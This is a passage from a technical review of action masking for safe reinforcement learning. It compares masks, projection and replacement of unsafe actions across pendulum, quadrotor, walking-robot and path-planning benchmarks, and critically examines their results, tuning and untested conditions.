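On the quadrotor, the average return was −157 without a safeguard, −251 with the ray mask and −333 with projection. The confidence intervals for the two safeguards overlap, so the ray mask's advantage is uncertain. With an added distance loss, projection performed about as well as training without a safeguard. One pendulum run still got stuck, and Walter and colleagues say this may be because the loss weight was too small.

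They also tried ignoring the ray mask's Jacobian and passing the gradient through unchanged. This keeps the gradient strong, and its direction is correct if the best action is safe. If the best action is unsafe, the policy can settle where the line from the centre of the safe set to that action crosses the set's edge, which may not be the best safe action. With this shortcut, two of ten runs got stuck on the pendulum and energy management tasks, and one did on the quadrotor.

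### What one-to-one masks give up

A one-to-one mask avoids action aliasing, because different raw actions always lead to different executed actions, except where the raw action has to be clipped first. The price is that it changes safe actions too. The steering example shows the trade-off in the slope of each method, which is how much the executed action changes when the raw action changes slightly:

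| Raw action | Projection | Linear ray mask | Hyperbolic ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.01 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.03 |

Each method maps a range of length 2 onto a safe range of length 0.8, so its average slope is 0.4. Projection has a slope of 1 among the safe actions and 0 outside them, while the linear mask has a slope of 0.4 everywhere. The hyperbolic mask lies in between. Walter and colleagues found that it too benefited from a distance loss. With that loss, it gave the best results on the quadrotor, and all ten runs converged.

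Projection should therefore disturb learning less when the policy already chooses mostly safe actions, and a mask should help when the policy's original actions are often unsafe. The mask's advantage is smaller when the safe set is very small. If only 5% of the steering range were safe, the linear mask's slope would be 0.05, so a learner that differentiates through the mask would get only a weak gradient from each action.

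On energy management, the ray mask did better than projection with SHAC and SAC but worse with PPO. Its average return was −8,793 with SHAC, against −89,167 for projection, and −1,843 with SAC, against −150,179. With PPO, the ray mask averaged −339,006 and projection −2,293, although the projection figure leaves out three of ten runs that never learned the task. Walter and colleagues attribute PPO's poor result with the ray mask to the weaker gradient along the rays. That can't be the direct cause, because their version of PPO treated the mask as part of the environment and never differentiated through it. Another possible cause is the smaller range of executed actions, which also shrinks PPO's random exploration, but they did not test it separately.

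## Does masking improve training in experiments?

Two benchmarks from the same group at the Technical University of Munich compared masking directly with other ways of keeping an agent's actions inside a safe set. In the 2023 benchmark, agents did best on average when a safety layer replaced their unsafe actions. In the 2024 benchmark, newer masks clearly beat replacement on two tasks and matched it on two others. Other groups have mostly tested related methods, with less favourable results for masks.

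### The 2023 benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues used two tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a 2D quadrotor hover. They combined each safeguard with three algorithms for continuous actions (TD3, SAC and PPO) and two for discrete actions (DQN and a discrete version of PPO). They trained each combination ten times, and all safeguards used the same set of safe states.

The pendulum barely separated the methods. Most agents ended with an average reward between −0.06 and −0.10, with or without a safeguard. The quadrotor was harder. Without a safeguard, TD3, SAC and continuous PPO all failed to learn the task, with violation rates of about 95% even after training. The table gives the quadrotor scores of agents with a safeguard, for four of the algorithms:

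| Algorithm | Random replacement | Projection | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| Continuous PPO | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| Discrete PPO | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| DQN | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.15 |

The published reward formula gives only values between 0 and 1, so these scores are presumably the average reward minus 1, which would make 0 the best possible score.

Masking ranked first with TD3 and last with continuous PPO. The overall average favours replacement, but it also includes DQN and discrete PPO, which used ordinary discrete masks, so it doesn't measure continuous masking alone.

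The continuous mask was the early interval mask, a box with a fixed centre. The fixed centre may have mattered more than the box shape, since a centred box can exclude the strongest corrections when the drone drifts towards the edge of its safe region. The shape was probably not the main problem, because this version of the drone has separate actions for total thrust and tilt.

Discretising the actions worked surprisingly well. Discrete PPO reached −0.11 without a safeguard and committed no violations after training, while the best safeguarded version of continuous PPO reached −0.27. When there are only two action dimensions, a discrete list of actions can be a good alternative to a continuous mask.

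### The 2024 benchmark

Stolz and colleagues tested their ray, generator and distributional masks with PPO on four tasks: reaching a goal past a round obstacle (Seeker), hovering with the 2D and 3D quadrotors, and walking within a power limit (Walker2D). They again trained each combination ten times. They tuned the learning settings separately for each method and task, with 50 trials each.

The table gives average test returns with standard deviations. The first row is the average share of the action range that the mask allows:

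| | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed share | 70% | 28% | 25% | about 8% |
| Plain PPO | −71 ± 20 | −0.80 ± 0.15 | −1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.2 ± 0.1 |
| Random replacement | −60 ± 20 | −0.25 ± 0.03 | −0.68 ± 0.09 | 235 ± 130 |
| Ray mask | −20 ± 16 | −0.26 ± 0.05 | −0.63 ± 0.03 | 1,942 ± 993 |
| Generator mask | 19 ± 22 | −0.25 ± 0.02 | −0.68 ± 0.07 | 1,444 ± 703 |
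| Distributional mask | −14 ± 20 | −0.23 ± 0.02 | −0.66 ± 0.02 | too slow to test |

Every mask beat plain PPO on every task the mask was tested on. The masks also clearly beat replacement on Seeker and Walker2D, but the differences on the quadrotors are too small to mean much.

From the first three tasks, Stolz and colleagues conclude that masking seems to beat replacement when the safe set is not too small. Walker2D doesn't fit this pattern, because it has the smallest safe set but masking's largest lead over replacement. The type of task may matter more than the size of the set. On the quadrotors, any safe action keeps the drone in a limited region around its target, so an occasional random replacement does little harm. Walking requires coordinated movements, which random actions disrupt. The experiments don't test this explanation.

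The Seeker result is less certain than it looks, partly because the agents explored at random during training but always executed their policy's preferred action in the tests. Replacement agents often reached the goal in training, yet none did in the ten test episodes that Stolz and colleagues illustrate. Their low test score is therefore partly due to the switch to a deterministic policy.

Some of the gap could also come from the tuning, which gave the replacement agent a learning rate of 0.0000019 on Seeker, over 400 times lower than the ray mask's 0.00083. Tuning each method separately is fairer in principle than forcing the same settings on all of them, but with only 50 trials, a method can end up with poor settings.

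### What the walking robot shows

Plain PPO scored almost nothing on Walker2D because an episode ends as soon as the robot exceeds the power limit. More than 92% of the action range is over the limit, so most episodes ended before the agent could learn anything about walking.

When Stolz and colleagues removed the limit, plain PPO learned a little more slowly than PPO with the ray mask but reached a return of 2,178 ± 1,238, slightly above the ray mask's 1,942 and well within the noise. Only 0.05% of plain PPO's actions would have respected the limit. The mask therefore let the robot walk about as well while obeying a strict limit, but there is little sign that it made walking easier to learn.

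Projection would have been a useful comparison here. The power limit restricts actions to a ball around zero, so projecting an action that exceeds it only means shortening the action to the allowed length. Stolz and colleagues did not test projection on any task, so we can't tell from their benchmark whether masks are better than projection.

Stolz and colleagues write that the ray mask outperformed the generator mask on Walker2D by a significant margin. But if the standard deviations describe the ten trained agents, the difference of 498 has a standard error of about 385. The ranking also depended on how many generators were used to approximate the ball. In early experiments with 12 generators instead of 36, the generator mask did better than the ray mask. They suspect that 36 latent coordinates are too many to learn well.

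### Training steps against training time

The masked agents generally needed fewer steps to learn, but each step took longer. These are the average training times in hours:

| | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.045 | 1.05 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Random replacement | 0.82 | 2.78 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| Ray mask | 0.87 | 3.14 | 2.03 | 0.96 |
| Generator mask | 0.70 | 2.53 | 1.53 | 0.56 |
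| Distributional mask | 1.62 | 4.08 | 3.13 | about 60 |

On Seeker, plain PPO could have taken 15 to 36 times as many steps in the time the masks needed. On the quadrotors, where simulation takes longer, masks made training take two to six times as long. Stolz and colleagues don't report a comparison with equal training time, and acknowledge that computing a tight safe set can take longer than collecting extra experience.

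Replacement took about as long as the faster masks because this version draws a random action from the safe set, so it must compute the set first. Using a backup action instead would avoid this step.

The group's later work on truncated policies sped up the sampling and corrected the gradient, so the 2024 figures for the distributional mask are out of date.

The trade-off is different on a real robot. A robot that acts ten times a second needs about 28 hours for a million steps, however fast its software is. A mask that halved the number of steps needed would save about 14 hours, as long as it could compute each safe set within a tenth of a second.

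### Tests by other groups

*Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest comparison from outside Munich. It compares 13 algorithms on four simulated robots with 12 different action limits, averaging each result over ten training runs. The limits, such as a cap on motor power, follow from a known formula, so they need no reachability computation.

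One of their methods, *radial squashing*, is the hyperbolic ray mask without the final rescaling, so the executed action can approach the edge of the acceptable set but never reach it.

Its main rival was projection in the environment, with a penalty for the size of the violation. Some of the average returns were:

| Robot and limit | TD3, projection with penalty | TD3, radial squashing | SAC, projection with penalty | SAC, radial squashing |
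|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah, power | 8,475 | 8,736 | 9,973 | 7,904 |
| Hopper, power and joint angles | 3,261 | 3,251 | 2,992 | 3,300 |
| Walker2D, power | 4,898 | 4,341 | 4,595 | 4,319 |
| Reacher, small disc | 19.7 | 18.8 | 19.5 | 15.7 |
| Reacher, ellipse that changes with the elbow angle | 18.5 | 17.8 | 18.5 | −2.3 |

Radial squashing had a higher average than projection with a penalty on three of the 12 limits with TD3 and on four with SAC. Many of the differences are small, but they don't suggest that agents generally learn better with a mask than with projection and a penalty.

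Kasaura and colleagues don't explain SAC's two poor results on Reacher. The entropy target might have contributed, because their version of SAC measures entropy after the mapping. The disc has a radius of about 0.22, so no policy on it can have an entropy above −1.85. With the usual target of −2 for two actions, SAC would keep the policy almost uniformly random. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the result was much worse with the ellipse, which is never smaller than the disc.

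The benchmark also shows how much better a new method can look when compared with a weak baseline. Earlier work often used a version of projection that trains the critic on executed actions but updates the policy at raw ones. On Half Cheetah with the same power limit, this version scored 6,062, the Frank–Wolfe method of Lin and colleagues scored 6,213, and projection using raw actions for both the critic and the policy scored 8,255, even without a penalty. In Lin and colleagues' own experiments, the Frank–Wolfe method had far outperformed projection.

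Kasaura and colleagues recommend SAC with projection in the environment as a first choice, since it was usually among the best methods and is fairly simple and fast. Hung and colleagues later reported that their rejection-sampling agents learned faster than existing methods, in both steps and hours. Those agents also learn from the penalty for rejected proposals, so the result doesn't show that truncation alone speeds up learning.

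### Learned mappings and obstacles

Theile and colleagues, a separate research group, tested a learned mapping instead of a verified mask. In their first task, a simulated seven-joint robot arm had to reach a target among up to 20 spherical obstacles. The arm has no inertia, so checking one step ahead is enough, and standing still is always safe.

Replacing unsafe actions with no movement made PPO learn poorly at the start, probably because most of the actions it first proposed were unsafe and the arm hardly moved. Drawing new actions until one was safe helped at first but later made training unstable. Theile and colleagues attribute the instability to wrong probability ratios in PPO, as expected when a truncated policy's probabilities are computed without the normalising constant.

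Projection and the learned mapping both worked much better, with the mapping slightly ahead. The best version had no violations. It combined the mapping with replacement, which caught the few remaining unsafe actions.

The second task was path planning for an aircraft that must keep its speed and can't turn sharply. The agent chose a curved path with five parameters, and a rough test checked 64 points along it for collisions and tight turns. Safe paths can lie on either side of an obstacle, so the safe set can have separate pieces. SAC barely learned the task, even when it redrew unsafe actions. Projection did better because it pushed the aircraft around obstacles, and the learned mapping did better still. With the learned mapping, performance rose a second time after 5 to 10 million steps, when the agent seemed to start planning around obstacles itself.

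These experiments also give some evidence about which action to store. In preliminary tests, SAC agents whose critic learned from executed actions did no better than ordinary SAC. Theile and colleagues therefore trained both the policy and the critic on the mapping's inputs, which treats the mapping as part of the environment. However, they trained only three agents per method.

Brosowsky and colleagues (2021) directly compared masking with projection on an adaptive cruise control task, and masking converged slightly faster, according to a review by Krasowski and colleagues.

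### Masks that give advice

A relevance mask can speed up learning by directing the agent towards good actions, even if the other actions are safe. In *CAMEL*, a large language model, Google's Gemini 2.0, receives a description of a simulated robot and writes a short Python program that controls it. The mask then restricts each joint command to within 0.3 of the program's choice, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the three-joint Hopper, that leaves at most 2.7% of the action range.

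The programs were poor controllers. The ones used for training scored 408 on Hopper, 225 on Walker2D and 382 on Ant, a four-legged robot, while fully trained agents scored between 3,200 and 5,200. The researchers generated five programs per robot and chose one by watching videos. Returns alone would have been misleading, because a Hopper that stands still can earn about 1,000.

The probability of applying the mask falls from one to zero over the first fifth of training, so the agent can eventually choose actions outside the mask. The researchers trained each version ten times and tested the agents without a mask. On Ant, the language model's mask helped almost as much as one built around a fully trained agent. The benefit was smaller on Hopper. On Walker2D, where the program could only stand or tilt, the agent learned about as well as with no mask.

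Agents with a mask around random actions learned about as well as unmasked agents if the mask faded out and the network received the current bounds as an input. Without these two features, they failed to learn. A relevance mask that stays in place can therefore harm training if the advice is bad.

Even with the mask on, actions can fall outside the bounds because the algorithm adds exploration noise after masking. The printed formula also appears to contain an error, since network outputs between 0 and 1 would reach only the upper half of the interval. The outputs presumably run from −1 to 1.

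Discrete relevance masks can have a larger effect. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) describes an agent that stores and retrieves items in a buffer to reduce the number of colour changes. The agent needed 500,000 steps to reach positive rewards without a mask, but earned them from the first episode when a mask removed invalid actions. In 8 by 8 buffers, combining all the masks, including some based on rules of thumb, cut the number of colour changes by about half compared with using no mask.

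### Untested conditions

In the two Munich benchmarks, the tasks with a safe set computed from the dynamics have at most twelve state variables and four action dimensions. Walker2D has six action dimensions, but its mask is a fixed power limit. All the masks in these benchmarks use convex sets. Theile and colleagues tested safe sets made of separate pieces, but without a safety guarantee.

Both benchmarks also used only simulation. None of the masking studies in Krasowski and colleagues' 2023 review included a physical experiment, although several studies of replacement and projection did. The review lists six masking studies on driving and one on power systems, but none on drones or robot arms.

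Experiments have also rarely tested masking with an inaccurate safety model. In the 2023 quadrotor task, the simulated disturbances came from the same bounded set that the safety computation assumed. The 3D quadrotor of Stolz and colleagues follows linear equations, so a linear model describes it exactly. A real drone has delays, sensor noise and aerodynamic effects that the model may miss. Wider disturbance bounds can cover these effects but shrink the safe set. Neither benchmark measured how quickly masking loses its advantage as the set shrinks.
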